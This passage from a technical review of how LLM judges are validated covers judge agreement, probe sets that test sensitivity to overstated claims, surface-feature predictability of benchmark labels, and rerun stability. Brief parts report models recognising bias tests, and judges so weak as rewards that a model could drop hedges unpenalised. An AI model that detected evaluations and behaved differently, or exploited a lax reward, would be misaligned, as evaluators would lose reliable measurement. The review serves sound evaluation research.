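| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
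| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging five judges closes most of the gap with one person, so the judges share many preferences with people but also have some of their own. Even so, five judges together do slightly worse than one person on two of the rubrics, and adding more judges would barely help.

The study can't identify where the shared preferences come from. All the judges used the same criteria for each rubric, so the preferences may come partly from the prompt. Favouritism toward related models is an unlikely cause, since judges rated answers from their own model family no differently than other judges did.

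### Agreement about which web page will win

Predicting an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion is a stricter test. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and measures which leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had models predict the winner from screenshots of both versions. Each judge voted 16 times per test, and the majority vote was its prediction.

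| Two judges | Kappa with each other | Kappa with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.21 and 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with two different prompts | 0.88 | 0.21 and 0.18 |

In 34 tests, each model's votes were unanimous, and the two models picked the same page every time. But in a later set of 33 tests in which all of Gemini 3 Flash's votes agreed, its predictions matched the outcome no better than chance (kappa −0.10). That sample is too small to show that unanimous predictions are useless, but it gives no reason to trust them. As with the juries described earlier, the 16 votes provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

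High agreement is unsurprising because the two different models both come from Google and the other pair is one model with two prompts. The outcomes are noisy, since 148 of the 336 tests with a recorded winner had no statistically significant difference between the pages, but this noise does not explain the low kappas. Across a larger set of tests, Gemini 3 Flash's kappa was 0.14 overall and 0.11 on those with a significant winner. Dooskin suggests that the model and the people who recorded the winners apply the same ideas about good web design in doubtful cases.

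Fifteen professionals who run such tests did no better. On 50 tests with significant winners, their average kappa was 0.53 with each other and −0.03 with the outcomes. Shared beliefs can therefore create agreement among people as well as models, perhaps partly because a screenshot contains little information about which page will sell more. A judge that reports which page looks better might measure that accurately and be wrong only as a predictor of sales.

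The paper comes from Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction. The unfavourable results are more credible because they weaken the case for the company's own product.

### Weak agreement with unreliable labels

The same formula can also be used to rebut a claim that judges share a bias. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three LLM judges and three senior law students rated legal analyses that GPT-5.4 wrote about 22 freedom-of-expression cases. For ratings of how thorough each step of an analysis was, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The judges' correlations with the students' average rating were 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid substitutes for people.

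With an alpha of 0.09 for a single student, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three students a reliability of about 0.23. Even if the judges and students were responding to the same quality, the expected correlation would be only $\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.23}$, or about 0.31. The actual correlations are a little lower on average, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The data mostly show that the students' ratings were too noisy to validate the judges, and they don't show that the judges share a bias that the students lack.

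The low alphas partly reflect how similar the analyses were. Almost all the students' ratings were near the top of the scale, and 87% of them were within one point of each other. The judges and the students also ranked the three prompts GPT-5.4 used in the same order, so they may agree about which prompt is better even though they don't agree about individual analyses.

### When agreement reflects a shared standard

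Judges can also agree because they know the same standard and apply it correctly. Two accountants can agree that a set of accounts contains an error without sharing a rubric. In one of Song and colleagues' cases, three judges with separately written rubrics gave a financial report 4.53, 4.60 and 4.68, and all three marked it down because it contained invented sales figures. This is better evidence that judges are correctly applying a shared standard than three similar scores under one rubric, because the judges made the same specific objection while using different rubrics.

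Song and colleagues report that the same pattern holds more widely. When judges wrote their own rubrics, agreement rose by 0.27 on academic writing and 0.22 on educational writing, where established conventions exist, but fell by 0.06 on literature. If this is right, a shared rubric can't explain why judges agree in the first two fields. However, the paper also reports that agreement fell by 0.18 overall at the same temperature, and it places finance and politics between these extremes. Such a large overall fall is hard to reconcile with the results for each field, unless much of the original agreement came from differences between fields. Without human labels, the paper also can't rule out that the judges share a mistaken idea of the standard.

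*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason to take agreement seriously. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better, but all 19 rated the second as more specific.

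This suggests that judges often identify the same features but weight them differently. It also supports a more favourable reading of Song and colleagues' experiment, namely that shared dimension names raise agreement by getting the judges to answer the same question. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them, agreeing on 58% of overall choices but 93% of attribute comparisons.

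The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement because it leaves out two judges with severe position bias and every comparison in which a judge was undecided or changed its answer when the order changed. With all 21 judges, it is 83.6%. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, at 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for the correctness of the final answer, where chance would be 50%.

Reference labels can help decide how much each attribute should count. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' attribute comparisons and used reference labels to fit new weights. On answers set aside for testing, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and agreement rose for all 21 judges.

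Agreement between judges can be useful without labels. *CalibratedRubric* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses it to estimate how measurable each rubric item is, then removes the items that score poorly. This raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench. Removing an item that judges can't apply consistently reduces noise, whereas rewriting it commits them to a reading that may be wrong. But removing items risks construct underrepresentation, because a criterion such as originality may be hard to apply and still matter.

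### Controls for each source of agreement

Each source of agreement needs its own control.

| Possible source | Control |
|---|---|
| Shared rubric | Use several separately written rubrics for the same construct, and compare the scores from each with human labels |
| Rewritten rubric | Make the same kind of edit to randomly chosen clauses |
| Tie rule | Calculate the agreement that random choices would produce at the same tie rates, and report how often judges pick opposite winners |
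| Visible verdict | Have a random half of the raters score before they see the judge's verdict |
| Shared model preferences | Measure agreement between judges, between people, and between judges and people on the same items, or use an outcome that doesn't depend on opinion |

A team can separate the effect of the rubric from that of the judge by varying both. Suppose scores correlate at 0.75 when two judges use the same rubric, 0.60 when one judge uses two rubrics, and 0.40 when both the judge and the rubric differ. Sharing a rubric then adds 0.35 to the correlation, and sharing a judge adds 0.20. The remaining 0.40 doesn't depend on sharing either, so it is the best candidate for real agreement about quality. It may still reflect preferences common to all language models, which a team can detect only by using human labels or outside outcomes.

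The rubrics in this comparison have to define the same construct, or the correlation will fall simply because they measure different things. To arrange this, several people can each draft a rubric from the same written definition without seeing the others' drafts.

Few teams have the resources to run every control, but a small number of labels is more useful if the team chooses carefully which items to label. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find the rubric's ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what each clause should mean. The team should then check the finished rubric on different labelled items.

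## Matched probe sets that test what a judge responds to

A *matched probe set* directly tests what a judge responds to, which agreement doesn't show. It consists of pairs of items that differ in only one controlled way, and the researcher knows in advance whether that difference should affect the verdict.

### One sentence, edited both ways

In this invented example, a judge decides whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. The evidence is a small trial in men over 60 that found weak signs of an effect. The judge should pass the original sentence, "The drug may lower blood pressure in older men".

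| Edit | Edited sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change the word order | In older men, the drug may lower blood pressure. | Pass |
| Widen the population | The drug may lower blood pressure in adults. | Fail |
| Remove the hedge | The drug lowers blood pressure in older men. | Fail |

The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the verdict should change. Deleting "may" overstates the evidence, while rewriting the whole text in formal prose might not. Whether the verdict should change also depends on what the judge is measuring, because a formal rewrite is neutral for overstatement but not for tone.

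Ribeiro and colleagues proposed both kinds of test for language software in 2020, in a method called CheckList. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) applied them to LLM judges, with one set of edits that should lower an answer's score and another set of neutral edits that should not change it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes both kinds. Most work on judges' biases has used only neutral edits.

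### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the two tests into a pair of numbers. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared correction methods.) If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on item $x$ and $Tx$ is the edited item, then

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for neutral edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for construct-changing edits}.$$

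$S$ is *invariance* and $R$ is *construct sensitivity*. A judge that changes its verdict after 6 of 100 neutral edits and 40 of 100 construct-changing ones has an $S$ of 0.94 and an $R$ of 0.40.

A judge that always answers "pass" has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0. It is useless, yet it would get a perfect score on every test of position bias, length bias or consistency. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1.

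Chen and colleagues go too far in arguing that no single number can tell a valid judge from a broken one. The counterpart of Youden's $J$, $S + R - 1$, is 0 for both of these broken judges and 1 only for a perfect one. Reporting both $S$ and $R$ is still better, because a single number hides which fault a judge has.

Comparisons of $R$ are fair only between judges with the same $S$, because a judge can raise its $R$ by changing its verdict more readily, which lowers its $S$. Suppose judge P changes its verdict after 30% of neutral edits and 50% of construct-changing ones, while judge Q does so after 5% and 40%. P has the higher $R$. If the judges give numerical grades, the researcher can move P's pass mark until P also changes its verdict after only 5% of neutral edits. If P's $R$ then falls to 0.20, Q is the better judge.

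### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They used seven types of construct-changing edit and five types intended to be neutral, such as changes of format or word order. Four of the construct-changing types widened a claim's *scope*, the set of situations it covers, for instance by turning "some" into "all". The other three raised its *strength*, how firmly it is stated, by removing a hedge, adding a word such as "substantially", or deleting the conditions under which the effect appeared.

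Three people decided which edits should change the verdict and in which direction, because if a model had decided, the experiment would only have compared one model with another. They saw both versions in random order, without knowing which was the original, and marked which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked that the facts had stayed the same, and a third did the judging.

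Any two annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if the majority's answer matched the intended effect, and they dropped any type of edit on which agreement was below 75%. Of 478 pairs, 246 construct-changing and 96 neutral ones remained. They based this cutoff on raw agreement because a kappa cutoff would have excluded some of the clearest edits. On changes of register, annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.32 because almost every label was "same".

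Each judge then graded the sentences, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts with a cutoff at which $S$ was at least 0.90.

| Judge | $S$ | $R$ | $R$, scope | $R$, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
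| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that people said made the claim overreach. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 44% of the second kind.

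The judges missed changes of strength more often than changes of scope, by 12.1 points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). The gap was in the same direction for every judge, though it was only 0.3 points for Llama 4 Scout. The size of the edits doesn't explain the gap, because the median change in length was about 5% for both kinds.

Deleting a condition, grouped here as a strength edit, could also count as a scope edit because it widens the set of situations a claim covers. Judges caught deleted conditions 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four scope edits. Moving this edit to the scope group would widen the gap between the two groups' average catch rates to about 16 points. Under either grouping, judges most often missed removed hedges (caught 21.0% of the time) and added intensifiers (23.5%). A developer who used such a judge as a reward would do little to discourage a model from dropping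 hedges.

The values of $S$ differ, ranging from 0.906 to 0.979, or from nine changed verdicts to two among 96 pairs, so DeepSeek's lead over GLM could come entirely from its lower $S$. All seven judges are small or low-cost models, and stronger ones may do better. The study reports covering four domains but doesn't name them or give separate results for each. It also used only one fixed prompt, so it can't show whether the judges would catch more removed hedges if told to look for hedges.

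Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate narrows its scope but raises its strength. They had tested neither this claim nor their prediction that majority voting would raise $S$ without raising $R$.

### Padding that people did not find neutral

The annotators rejected two of the five supposedly neutral types of edit. One padded a sentence with extra words, and the other added a clause restating something the sentence already named. In a first batch, the model that wrote the edits had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something that wasn't in the evidence. In 31 of 46 pairs, a majority of annotators said the edit had changed the claim.

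Three revisions of the writing prompt failed to stop this. An automatic filter for such phrases cut the number to 5 of 46, but the annotators still disagreed. One thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it, and the instructions didn't cover the question. Agreement was 69% for padding and 40% for restatement, so the researchers dropped both types.

As a result, the $S$ of 0.945 covers only format, register and word order. It does not cover length, the surface feature that fooled two of the three judges in Zheng and colleagues' padded-list experiment. Judges could be noticeably less invariant in ordinary use.

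Other studies often skip this check. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reviews earlier audits and finds that some assumed their edits were harmless, some checked a small sample and some didn't verify it at all. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) is more careful. Four of its seven bias tests add a note before or after the answer without changing the answer itself, so these edits are neutral by construction. For the two tests that reword the answer, three annotators compared each of 500 edited answers with its original.

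### Changes in the wrong direction and changes too small to see

$R$ counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with Zheng and colleagues' study, reports how much this can matter. Mistral-7B wrote two replies for each of 493 conversation-rubric pairs, one meant to satisfy the rubric and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B judged each reply separately.

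| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict differed in the right direction | 186 | 37.7% |
| Verdict differed in the wrong direction | 88 | 17.8% |
| Same verdict for both replies | 219 | 44.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B has an $R$ of 0.56 here by Chen and colleagues' definition, but it got both verdicts right in only 38% of the pairs and changed its verdict in the wrong direction in 18%. A judge that tossed a coin would have an $R$ of 0.50, with half of its changes in the wrong direction. Subtracting the wrong changes from the right ones is a much better measure, and gives 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0 for the coin. Chen and colleagues don't split their results by direction, so they would miss consistent changes in the wrong direction. Random changes probably account for little of their $R$, since their judges changed only 5.5% of verdicts after neutral edits.

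$R$ can also be too low. A judge that lowers a grade from 8 to 6 after an edit has responded to it, but if the pass mark is 5, the verdict stays the same. Judges that use only a few grades leave the researcher little choice of cutoff. GLM-4.7 Flash had two usable cutoffs in Chen and colleagues' study, which may partly explain its $R$ of 0.168. But a lack of cutoffs can't fully explain low sensitivity, because DeepSeek V4 Flash had nine and its $R$ was still only 0.245.

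A finer scale brings more noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had nine usable cutoffs, but when it regraded the same sentence at temperature zero, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Some of the grade changes after an edit would therefore have happened without the edit. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this when it tests reworded prompts by comparing each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeated runs where nothing changed.

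### Label sets that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can do fairly well on ordinary benchmarks without detecting real changes, which would explain why those benchmarks didn't show that judges miss so many of them. They trained simple predictors on the labels of public benchmarks to predict which of two answers was labeled as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

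| Label set | Correct guesses from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper describes this 55% to 67% range as covering five label sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual answers and has no paired result.

RewardBench limits the length of the preferred answers so that judges can't succeed by favouring long ones. Partly as a result, the preferred answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right about 60% of the time.

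Chen and colleagues propose reporting a label set's *validation power*, which is the agreement that people reach minus the agreement that surface features reach. People agreed with each other on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were left out, so the validation power would be roughly 14 points. That is the margin available for showing that a judge responds to something other than surface features. It is only a rough estimate because the human and surface-feature figures come from different selections of pairs.

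These results don't mean that judges rely on surface features. The judges in Norman and colleagues' comparison matched at least 79% of MT-Bench labels and 83% of RewardBench labels, well above the predictors' rates. The predictors also had an advantage, because they were trained on each set's own labels and the runs of three to five characters they used can be whole short words. People may also like longer answers, in which case length is part of the preference that MT-Bench measures.

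The cues that predict the labels also differ between label sets. Cao and colleagues found that picking the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favors long answers would therefore score well on Nectar and poorly on PPE Best-of-K.

Labels in some other sets are much easier to predict from surface features. Chen and colleagues ran the same test on a set by some of the same authors, where the label depends only on how a model produced each answer, and surface features predicted 99.6% of the labels. RM-Bench had the least predictable labels because its designers wrote every answer in three styles and paired right and wrong answers in every combination of styles, which makes style alone a poor guide to which answer is right. Matched probes apply the same idea by holding surface features nearly constant within each pair.

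### Separating formatting from position

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built a set of 375 pairs that measures several biases at once.

| Pairs | Difference between the two answers | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One is an expanded version of the other | Tie |
| 25 | One is cut to about 40% of its length | The complete answer |
| 50 | None | Tie |
| 100 | One uses markdown (headings, bullets, bold) and one is plain prose | Tie |
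| 150 | Different models wrote them | Tie |

The set originally had only 50 formatting pairs, all with the markdown answer first, so a judge's preference for that answer could have come from its formatting or its position. Soumik added a mirrored copy of every pair with the prose answer first. If $m$ is the judge's preference for markdown, $p$ is its preference for the first answer, and the two effects are additive, the original pairs measure $m + p$ and the mirrored ones measure $m - p$. The average of the two scores is $m$, and half their difference is $p$. For instance, scores of 0.80 and 0.72 would mean a formatting preference of 0.76 and a position preference of 0.04.

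The score is the share of verdicts favoring markdown minus the share favoring prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the design is now more interesting than the scores.

Whether this is a bias depends on whether a tie is the right verdict. Two people, one of them the author, compared 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it 97% of the time, clearly more often than they did. Sixty human verdicts are too few to distinguish Llama's 73% from 57%. The preference for markdown was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so judges may prefer it partly because lists and headings are useful in technical answers.

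Nobody checked that the expanded answers were neutral. They averaged 178 words, against 64 for the originals, and the model that wrote them had instructions to add detail without adding facts. Many of the expansions probably did change the content, given what Chen and colleagues found about much smaller padding edits.

Identical answers are a weak test of position bias, because a judge given the same text twice can easily call a tie. Position bias was at most 0.04 on the identical answers, but Norman and colleagues found clear position bias on answers that differed.

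Soumik also varied the prompting protocol. The next table gives each judge's preference for the longer answer in the expansion pairs, first with a plain prompt and then with a protocol that combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Combined protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 |
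| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

With 50 pairs these scores are imprecise, but the protocol seems to have made two judges start preferring longer answers. The same protocol raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench by 11.5 points. Since surface features alone predict two thirds of those votes, some of that gain could come from favouring longer answers. Unlike human votes, probes with a known correct verdict can reveal this preference.

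Crossing also works when the correct answer is known. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour English, using multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Each pair contained a right answer and a wrong one in different languages, and almost all the judges saw the pairs in both orders. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili, it has a 20-point preference for English that subject knowledge can't explain. Most of the judges favoured English answers when the question was in English.

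### Why a model should not certify the probes

Human checks are the most expensive part of a probe set, but a model can be a poor substitute for them. An early version of Chen and colleagues' procedure kept a construct-changing edit only if a checking model classified the edited claim as stronger. The model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. With that filter, the probe set would have contained only edits whose effect a model can already recognize, and the judges would have looked far more sensitive.

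Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied the same problem in tests of grammar. These tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of almost identical sentences in which only one is acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 of the pairs, at most half the people chose the sentence that the benchmark's designers had labelled acceptable.

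When three current models chose the more natural sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with disputed labels, while a single person caught 47%. A validator that approved every label would also agree with the majority on about 95% of pairs, but it would catch none of the bad labels.

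The LLM validators also flagged good pairs, and which pairs they flagged matters more than how many. Tang and Qu tested ten open models on the English pairs and 1,693 French ones. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those the main LLM validator had flagged than on the rest. Deleting every pair it flagged raised the models' average absolute score by 5.6 points but barely changed their ranking. Deleting the same number of pairs at random didn't change the average score.

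The filter's effect could arise because any rater's disagreement marks a difficult pair. Tang and Qu found that pairs flagged by one person were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. This explains much of the effect in the English and French data, but not all of it. In a Dutch replication, the pairs the filter removed were again harder for models, by 13.4 points, but the difference between the filter and a single human rater was too small to distinguish from chance.

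Models can still write and screen probes if people make the final decisions. When a model flags a pair, Tang and Qu recommend sending it to human judges instead of deleting it.

It also helps to test whether a finished probe set ranks judges correctly. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) used AI agents to design probes for judges that check whether a text is faithful to its source. The resulting ranking of 11 judges had a correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for probes from *Judge Reliability Harness*. Eleven judges is a small sample, and the comparison comes from the *SANE* paper itself, but the large gap suggests that automatically written probes can be either informative or nearly worthless.

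### Planted effects and tests that models recognise

A judge may pass a bias test because it has no bias or because the test is too weak to find one. Researchers can tell the difference by planting an effect of known size and checking that their analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tests whether five models treat applicants for jobs, loans and medical care differently according to the race and gender their names suggest. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a significant difference after correction. They then planted disparities in the medical rankings.

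| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The design reliably detects disparities of 0.25 or more but could miss one of 0.10. An earlier study had reported even smaller effects, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected five times as many rankings for job applications. This let them rule out a penalty of the size that study had reported for job applications, but not for loans or medical care.

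A team can run the same check with little extra work by switching a known share of its judge's recorded verdicts to favour, say, the longer answer, and rerunning the analysis. This tests the statistics and the sample size, but not whether the probes would trigger a judge's bias.

Probes can fail to show what a judge responds to if the model can identify their purpose. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave a model four applications that differed only in names suggesting different races, it ranked them equal every time. It never ranked them equal when the applications also differed in quality, which disguised the test. Asked what the request was for, models described 89% of the undisguised cases as tests of fairness or bias.

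The design can't show whether the models recognised the test and hid a preference or simply judged the applications equal. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and a tie is the reasonable verdict on otherwise identical applications.

The question about purpose was also unreliable. Models picked "a test of fairness" for 74% of disguised sets with no racial contrast when it was a multiple-choice option, but described only 5% of those sets that way when they answered in their own words.

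It is sensible not to show a judge both versions of a probe item side by side. A judge that grades single answers can see each version in a separate call, mixed in with ordinary items. A pairwise judge can compare each version with the same third answer.

Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in one of their checks. The schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, so rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with those names by 0.32 points. When the applications were the same, the effect was −0.01. Running every edit on every base item prevents this kind of mistake.

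### Building a probe set

1. **Choose the construct.** Define it in a sentence or two, then list the types of edit and write down whether each should change the verdict, and in which direction. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting judges, requires such a declaration for every type of edit.
2. **Write the pairs.** Start from items like those the judge will grade in use, and make both neutral and construct-changing edits to each one. Keep the changes in length and format similar for the two kinds.
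3. **Have people check them blind.** At least three people should see the two versions in random order, with "no difference" as an option. Drop the pairs on which the majority contradicts the intended effect, and report how many those were for each type of edit.
4. **Swap the order.** If the judge compares answers, run every pair both ways, and make sure that no feature, such as markdown, always appears in the same position.
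5. **Freeze the protocol.** Fix the prompts, the parser, the tie rule and any cutoff before running the judge on the probes. Use separate practice pairs to choose them.
6. **Run every combination of judge and prompt** on the same pairs. Include some unedited items twice, to measure how often verdicts change for no reason.
7. **Compare the combinations pair by pair**, separately for neutral and construct-changing edits.

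About 200 neutral pairs are enough to estimate $S$ to within 3 points if $S$ is near 0.95. Estimating $R$ to within 5 points takes about 320 construct-changing pairs if $R$ is near 0.30.

### Comparing two prompts with McNemar's test

Because every prompt runs on the same pairs, the team can compare two prompts with McNemar's test. If $b$ is the number of pairs that only the first prompt gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right, then

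$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}.$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Here are invented results for one judge with two prompts on 200 construct-changing pairs, where "caught" means the verdict changed in the right direction.

| | Prompt 2 caught it | Prompt 2 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 caught it | 50 | 12 |
| Prompt 1 missed it | 30 | 108 |

Prompt 1 caught 62 of the edits (31%) and prompt 2 caught 80 (40%). With $b$ = 12 and $c$ = 30, $\chi^2$ is 17²/42, or 6.9, and p is about 0.009. A test that treated the two results as separate samples would give a p of about 0.06, because it ignores that both prompts were run on the same pairs.

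The team still has to check the neutral edits. Suppose that on 200 neutral pairs, the judge wrongly changed its verdict on 14 pairs only with prompt 2 and on 4 pairs only with prompt 1. Then $\chi^2$ is 9²/18, or 4.5, and p is about 0.03. Prompt 2 has a higher $R$ but a lower $S$, so it may only make the judge more likely to change its verdict after any edit. To check this, the team would have to adjust the cutoff on practice pairs until both prompts had the same $S$, then compare $R$ again on new pairs.

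The same test works for agreement with human labels. When Soumik switched Claude Sonnet 4 from the plain prompt to the combined protocol on 400 MT-Bench items, 69 verdicts went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, which gives a $\chi^2$ of 22.0. For GPT-4o, 42 verdicts became right and 39 became wrong, so its accuracy hardly changed even though a fifth of its verdicts had switched between right and wrong.

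McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a team makes five probes from one sentence, the judge may get all five right or wrong for the same reason, and the p-value will be too small. To account for this, Chen and colleagues resampled whole base sentences, with all their edits, when calculating their intervals.

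## Repeated tests of the same judge over time

Tests with human labels and probe sets show how a judge behaves on the day of the test. A team that keeps using the judge also needs to know whether the same request will get the same verdict next week, and whether scores from different months are comparable.

### What can change when the request does not

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Above temperature zero, it picks each token partly at random, so identical requests can get different replies. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should in theory get the same reply.

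An LLM judge on a shared server often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. The server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too.

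Two runs of the same judge on the same afternoon differ mostly because of sampling and batching. Runs months apart may also differ because the provider has updated its software or the model without changing the model's name, or because the team has switched to an announced new version and kept its old prompt. To tell the effect of an update from ordinary noise, a team needs to know how much same-day runs differ.

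*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this instability within one judge from bias, sensitivity to the prompt, and disagreement between judges.

### Verdicts, averages and rankings

An average score can be stable while many of the verdicts behind it change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The judge saw each pair in both orders. Yorke ran the default protocol three times on one day, at temperature zero and with a fixed model version. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but any two runs gave different outcomes (win, loss or tie) on an average of 21.2% of prompts.

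The changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict moved towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 prompts and towards o3-mini on 49. If each change was between a tie and a win, the simple win rate would shift by seven half-wins in 500, or 0.7 percentage points.

A leaderboard position can be less stable than the average it comes from. In Yorke's three runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models, because several of its neighbours were within about two points of it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, similarly reports that over ten runs of one judge, the confidence intervals for average scores were narrow but about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models.

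The 21.2% is probably high for judges in general, because Yorke chose two models that were almost level. Reruns changed the outcome for 43% of the prompts that had been exact ties but only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. When Yorke asked for a verdict without any reasoning, reruns changed only 2% to 7% of outcomes, perhaps because small numerical differences have less chance to build up in a short reply. But with the default criteria, this protocol also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. The study had no human labels to show which protocol was more accurate.

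Yorke also used reruns as a baseline for prompt changes, as *JudgeSense* does. Criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, only 6.7 percentage points more than the average for unchanged reruns of the two protocols.

### A judge that failed its own entrance test

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to find out whether a judge can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. They first required the judge to pass repeatability tests with thresholds fixed in advance. It failed, so they never reached their original question. The paper reports 52,988 attempted requests, but its two main results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

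In the first test, the judge, Qwen3.7-plus, read part of each solution that another model had written, four for each of 80 arithmetic problems, and estimated the probability that the solution would end correctly. In the second test, a judge ranked ten solutions at once, and Zhu and Zhang sent identical requests the next day.

| Test | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation between repeats in the same run | 0.90 | 0.40 |
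| Identical full rankings the next day | 99% | 78% |

The correlation was only 0.40 largely because the judge gave the four solutions to each problem such similar probability estimates. An estimate typically moved by only 0.007 on repeat, but the four estimates for a problem typically spanned only 0.011, and the closest two differed by about 0.0000000003. In 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. This is an extreme case of the range restriction described earlier. When the judge saw half of each solution, the median correlation was 0.77. The median was zero when the judge saw only a quarter, at which point the solutions had hardly diverged. It was also zero when the judge saw the full solutions, and those with the same outcome looked alike.

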